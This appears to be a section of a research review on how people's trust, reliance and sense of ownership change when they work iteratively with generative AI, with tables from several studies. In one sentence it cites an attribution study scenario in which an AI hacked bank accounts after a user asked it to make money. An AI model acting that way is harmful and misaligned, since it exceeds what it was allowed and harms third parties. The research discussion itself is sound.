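Few studies vary an AI's quality and measure both reliance and ownership over repeated use. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) measures ownership, text quality and reliance on the AI, but in a single session of about 30 minutes. Long and colleagues followed people for three weeks but did not vary the tool's quality.

A fuller experiment could randomly assign people a stronger or weaker model under the same name and follow their work for several weeks. Some users in each group could delegate as much as they liked. The others would have to write their own plan and make the final edits, so that their contribution stayed roughly the same with either model. If the stronger model reduced the feeling of ownership only among people who were free to delegate, greater reliance would probably be the cause. If it also reduced that feeling among the others,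 the quality of the output would probably matter in itself.

The researchers could record how much of the AI's text people kept, and ask them separately how good the text was, how much they trusted the system and how much the work felt like their own. Swapping the two models for some users halfway through would show whether people go back to doing more of the work themselves when an assistant gets worse, and whether their sense of ownership returns when they do.

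## Whether the findings hold for iterative work with generative models

In most of the experiments on how trust changes, people sorted ships, dots or drinking glasses with an aid that gave one answer, either right or wrong. A generative model produces text, code or images, and people often work with it over many turns. A programmer, for example, asks for a feature, reads the code, requests changes and stops when the result is good enough. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* that much of the research on AI errors used simple recommendations, and that it is unclear how far the results extend to this kind of work.

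### How generative work differs from a decision task

Writing and design tasks often have no single right answer. This is a problem for the learning view, because a writer without outcome feedback may count every fluent draft as a success. Her trust would then rise whether or not the drafts were good, and would be slow to fall if they got worse. Jones and colleagues' participants had a similar problem when nobody told them the correct answers. Programmers get partial feedback, because tests can show that code runs but not that it will be easy to maintain.

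A generative model can also give different outputs for the same prompt. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) asked language models each of its questions ten times and found that some answers conflicted. Two runs of Gemini 3.1, both rated highly for quality, agreed on the default file permissions for Linux, but only one recommended stricter settings for private data. This variation makes a real decline harder to notice but limits the harm from an incompatible update.

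Users don't always think less of a model when its responses vary. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a think-aloud study of people using ChatGPT, identified inconsistency as one of three features likely to affect reliance. One participant who got inconsistent answers to simple questions said, "I don't trust it as much." But in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025), showing people several responses at once had no significant effect on how they saw the system, and some took disagreement between responses as a sign of broad knowledge.

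A user's prompt may be partly to blame for a poor output. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), people judged scenarios in which an AI behaved badly, and the more experienced users often blamed the person's prompting. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), people blamed the AI more than the user (78.4 vs 45 on average). However, the AI in that scenario had hacked bank accounts after a user asked it to make money, which is very different from writing a weak paragraph.

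Users lose less trust in a system when they blame some of its failures on themselves. In the earlier example, the programmer's belief in the assistant rose to 78 per cent after 40 of her first 50 suggestions worked. If she blames five of the ten failures on her own prompts and ignores them, her belief is 47/55, or 85 per cent. Ignoring them is a mistake only if better prompts would not have helped. She may also lose confidence in herself, which the simple experiments rarely measured from one trial to the next.

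Users can also ask for a correction, whereas an error in a decision task is usually final. The earlier estimates of how much one failure reduces trust may therefore be too high for generative work. Suppose a user allows up to two corrections per task, and each has a 50 per cent chance of fixing the output.

| First attempts that succeed | Tasks that succeed in the end | Corrections needed per 100 tasks |
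|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 60 |
| 40% | 85% | 90 |

First attempts get worse by 20 percentage points, but finished work by only 5. A user who judged the assistant by its finished work might miss most of the decline, even though she would be making 50% more corrections.

Some errors persist when a user tries again. *Not One Belief* (2026) examined 81 trivia questions that a small, older model still got wrong after a user had asked again. Continuing to ask up to the fifth turn corrected two of the answers, and starting a new chat corrected none. Giving the model the right answer corrected 75 to 95 per cent, but a user who already knows the answer has little reason to ask. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites research in which models settled on a wrong reading of an unclear request and struggled to recover. A user in that position sees several failures in a row, the pattern that lowered trust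 most in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

Users can sometimes get a better answer by questioning the first one. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), Claude, GPT and Phi models were questioned about their answers. On answerable questions, they kept at least 97 per cent of their right answers, and one model corrected 62 to 70 per cent of its wrong ones. On questions that had no answer, all the models made more errors after users questioned a correct response. Even a successful correction may not fully restore trust. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), some participants trusted a chatbot less after it had made and corrected an error than they had before.

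### Trust and self-confidence during writing

*Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how trust changes during iterative work. It analyses data from 302 native English speakers who had used a language model in the past month. Each person had 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words, with a text editor and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 side by side on the screen. They could ask the model for anything, including a complete essay. The best tenth of the essays earned a bonus.

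After each response from the model, participants could work on their essay. Before sending another prompt, they had to rate from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the model to support them in the task and how confident they were that they could complete it on their own (*self-efficacy*). They could see their previous ratings, and the chat and editor stayed locked until they had answered.

On average, trust rose by 0.111 points per turn and self-efficacy fell by 0.115. People took an average of 4.67 turns, so each measure moved by about half a point over a typical session. Self-efficacy fell more slowly among people with higher trust. Park and colleagues also sorted people by whether their ratings moved at least two points from where they started.

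| Path over the session | People, by self-efficacy | People, by trust |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed about the same | 171 | 231 |
| Fell and stayed lower | 83 | 3 |
| Fell, then recovered | 33 | 16 |
| Rose and stayed higher | 12 | 47 |
| Rose, then fell back | 3 | 5 |

Trust was stable for 76.5 per cent of people, and most of those whose trust rose had started with lower trust. This pattern is partly inevitable, because nobody who began at 6 or 7 on the scale could rise by two points. Some of the movement may also reflect a slight change in the questions. The first rating was about language models and academic writing in general, while later ones were about this model and this essay.

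People used the model differently depending on how their self-efficacy and trust changed. Those whose self-efficacy fell and stayed lower asked for direct edits in a larger share of their requests than those whose self-efficacy was stable. They also more often went from asking for a draft to asking for edits, and from one request for edits to another. People whose self-efficacy recovered asked for feedback on their writing more often than those whose self-efficacy stayed low. People whose trust rose made more requests for information than those whose trust was stable.

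Park and colleagues measured authorship by comparing the model's text and ideas with the final essay, and by asking people how much they felt like the essay's author and in control of the process. People whose self-efficacy fell took more of the model's wording and ideas than those whose self-efficacy was stable. Sense of ownership was highest in the stable group, lower among people whose self-efficacy fell and then recovered, and lowest among those whose self-efficacy did not recover.

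The researchers did not assign the prompts, so the direction of causation is uncertain. Asking for edits might reduce people's confidence by leaving them fewer decisions to make, or people already losing confidence might ask for more edits. The programmer could test this on herself by spending a few weeks asking her assistant to review her code instead of rewriting it.

The groups with rising and stable trust did not differ significantly on any measure of authorship. This comparison is a poor test of whether trust is related to ownership, because both groups had fairly high trust on average (5.62 in the rising group and 6.25 in the stable group).

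Park and colleagues suggest that trust rose because people treated each fluent response as a success, which could happen even if the responses were poor. But the model may have written well, in which case higher trust was justified. Park and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because they did not assess the quality of each response or plant any errors. For the same reason, the fact that trust rarely fell does not show that failures matter less in writing than in simpler tasks. About a fifth of participants said that the ratings distracted them or made them think more about their choices, and everyone took part in only one session.

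### Errors on easy and hard tasks

Anthis and colleagues did control the errors. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to turn written prompts into diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams with their own prompts, earning 50 cents each time it worked. The computer drew a random price for each diagram, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under these rules, people do best by bidding what using the tool is worth to them.

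| Failures in ten attempts | Average bid | What a chance at 50 cents is worth at that success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

More failures reduced reliance, as the learning view predicts, but bids fell by only 6 cents while the value of the chance fell by 20 cents. Someone following the Beta-Bernoulli rule would respond this weakly if they gave their prior expectations as much weight as about 23 outputs. Participants may also have doubted their own ability to write a good prompt, which would make their bids depend less on the tool's record.

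The researchers expected failures on easy tasks to do more damage because they are more surprising. People who saw easy failures bid 23 cents on average and those who saw hard failures bid 25, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). However, easy failures lowered people's expectations of how useful AI would be to them more than hard failures did. In an exploratory analysis, bids were lower after five easy failures than after five hard ones, but only among people who rarely read or watched anything about AI.

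Current models are uneven in this way. They fail at some tasks that people find easy and succeed at others that people find hard, a pattern researchers call a *jagged frontier*. The experiment suggests that people do not avoid a tool just because its failures look strange. But similar average bids in the two conditions do not show whether people learned where the tool fails, which they would need to know to use an uneven model well. A user who had learned the pattern perfectly would bid less on the kind of diagram the tool got wrong and more on the kind it got right. Because the new diagrams ranged evenly from easy to hard, that user's average bid could be about the same in both conditions.

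Anthis and colleagues suggest that both patterns were easy to see and propose testing errors that are harder to predict. They designed the experiment to detect differences of about 5 cents, so it could have missed a smaller effect. Participants could not revise a diagram, and did not see the results of their own prompts until the end. The experiment therefore tests reactions to a generative tool's errors, but not to errors in iterative work.

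### What users report about errors and checking

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people about their everyday experience with hallucinations, which are plausible-sounding but false statements from a language model. The survey ran from December 2024 to January 2025, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of the 187 respondents who used language models, 49 per cent said that hallucinations had left their trust unchanged, 20 per cent reported a small fall and 31 per cent a large one.

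Those figures do not measure what happens after a person encounters a hallucination. Only 68 per cent said they had definitely encountered one, and some people lost trust when they saw the survey's example. "Unchanged" could also describe someone who had always been sceptical or whose trust had since recovered. Almost everyone in the sample still used language models, so the survey would have missed people who had given up on them after an error.

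Some respondents said their trust depended on the stakes. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but gave a figure of 70 to 80 per cent when the answer had to be correct. This fits Lee and See's definition of trust. A single rating of trust in ChatGPT would not show this difference.

Thirty-eight per cent of respondents said they always verified the model's output, 51 per cent said they did so selectively, and 11 per cent said they never did. People probably overstate how carefully they check. Ryser and colleagues note that some respondents who said they always verified outputs also accepted the model's summaries uncritically. They also cite a global survey in which 66 per cent of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. Chat logs alone would not show how often people check answers, because they often do so elsewhere.

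In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over about six months. Each time, participants also answered the same kinds of mathematical problem, from calculating a simple percentage to maximising profit under constraints.

| Measure | Wave 1 (21 people) | Wave 2 (36 people) | Wave 3 (23 people) |
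|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI daily | 52% | 64% | 96% |
| Perceived reliability of AI, out of 8 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Used AI for difficult problems | 52% | 53% | 74% |
| Confident they could check answers to difficult problems | 86% | 91% | 68% |
| Correct answers to the test problems | 75% | 76% | 72% |

People used AI more and rated it as more reliable, but their answers to the test problems did not improve. By the third wave, they were also less confident that they could check difficult answers. If that pattern is real, users came to rely more on AI while remaining poor at judging for themselves whether its answers were right, so they would be slow to notice if the system got worse.

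The samples are too small and unstable to establish this. Some people dropped out between waves and others joined, so the changes may partly reflect who answered. Roughly 18 of 21 people were confident in their checking in the first wave, compared with 15 of 22 in the third. The study had no comparison group. Confidence in checking also differs from skill at checking, since someone who has learned how convincing a wrong answer can look may be less confident and better calibrated.

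The figures for the hardest problem are especially unreliable. In the third wave, 94 per cent believed their solution was correct, but the paper gives two figures for how many were right, 48 per cent in one table and 13 per cent in another, so the gap is either 46 or 81 percentage points. The belief figure also covers only people who had used ChatGPT on the problem, whereas the accuracy figure covers everyone who answered it.

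Daily use did not mean that people worked iteratively. Hümmer and colleagues asked people which sequence of steps best described how they solved difficult or complex problems. Nobody in any wave chose repeatedly prompting ChatGPT and reformulating the request. In the third wave, the most common answer, chosen by 39 per cent, was to think first, search the internet, consult ChatGPT and then process the results. Results from a decision task may apply fairly well to someone who consults a model once and then checks its answer.

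### Whether iterating makes the work feel more like one's own

Iterating on an output might increase users' sense of ownership, because it gives them control and takes effort. But people who revise an output usually also tell the model more about themselves and what they want. *Vibe Interventions* (Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues, 2026) separated revising from sharing this information. Its 300 participants chose a goal of walking more, eating better or reducing screen time. Four groups of 60 received an app built by Claude Sonnet 5 to help them, and a fifth group received a standard app.

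All participants answered three questions about their interests and motivations, but the model received the answers for only two of the groups. This was the only difference between the personalised and ordinary apps, so personalisation required no extra work from the user. The researchers also varied whether people could request up to three revisions. The table gives average ownership, on a scale of 1 to 5, for the four groups with generated apps.

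| | Ordinary app | Personalised app |
|---|---|---|
| No revisions allowed | 2.88 | 3.49 |
| Up to three revisions allowed | 2.80 | 3.16 |

Without revisions, personalisation raised ownership by 0.61 points, a small to moderate effect (d = 0.42). When the app was not personalised, the option to revise had no detectable effect on ownership or any of the ten other outcomes. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that people may feel ownership of a product when they recognise themselves in it, even if they did little to make it. Their conclusion contrasts with the evidence that writing longer prompts increases ownership. The personalisation result also conflicts with Draxler and colleagues' earlier finding that personalisation alone did not increase ownership of AI-written text.

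The ownership result is exploratory, and the researchers did not correct it for the number of comparisons they made. No generated app did significantly better than the standard one on the outcomes they had chosen in advance. With 60 people per group, the study could have missed a small benefit from revising.

Among people who could revise, those who made more revisions liked their apps less and felt less ownership of them. Average ownership was 3.49 after one revision, 3.08 after two and 2.57 after three. People whose first app was poor had more reason to keep asking for changes, so these figures do not show that revising reduced ownership. Users' sense of control over the process did not fall with the number of revisions, which suggests that poor first apps explain the pattern better than revising does.

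The revisions also differed from those in a normal chat because the model rebuilt the whole app each time from the original plan and the latest request, without seeing the current version or earlier requests. It could therefore undo a change the user had already asked for, and one participant preferred an earlier version to the final one. A tool that edited only the relevant part might produce a different result. Ahmed and colleagues did not measure trust, so their study does not show how a failed revision affects it.

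### Which earlier findings hold

The table shows whether each of the main earlier findings holds in iterative work. "Untested" means these studies did not create the conditions needed to check the finding, so it may still be true.

| Earlier finding | Verdict for generative models | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People rely less on a system after seeing more failures | Supported | Bids for the diagram tool fell as failures rose, though less than its record justified |
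| People need outcome feedback to adjust to a system's quality | Supported for factual advice, untested for open-ended work | Jones and colleagues used language models as advisers, but their questions had right answers |
| Failures lower trust by more than the evidence warrants | Untested | Park and colleagues planted no errors, and Anthis and colleagues did not track trust after each output |
| Early experience outweighs later experience | Untested | None of these studies changed a model's quality and then followed the same users' trust over repeated revisions |
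| Expectations affect how people judge the same performance | Supported for ratings, untested for trust | Votes on unchanged chatbots became harsher over time |
| Users can miss a real decline | Weakly supported | Ding and colleagues' chatbot test had only 15 users, and the Claude Code complaints were hard to tell from normal variation |
| A more accurate update can harm people who know the old version | Partly supported | New language models lose some right answers, but the experiment that measured harm to users involved a simple classifier |
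| People who hand over more of the work feel less ownership | Supported | Writing experiments found this, and in Park and colleagues' study the people who took more of the model's text also felt less ownership |
| More effort increases ownership | Supported for longer prompts, contradicted for revisions | Ahmed and colleagues found no gain from revising, though their tool rebuilt the whole app each time |
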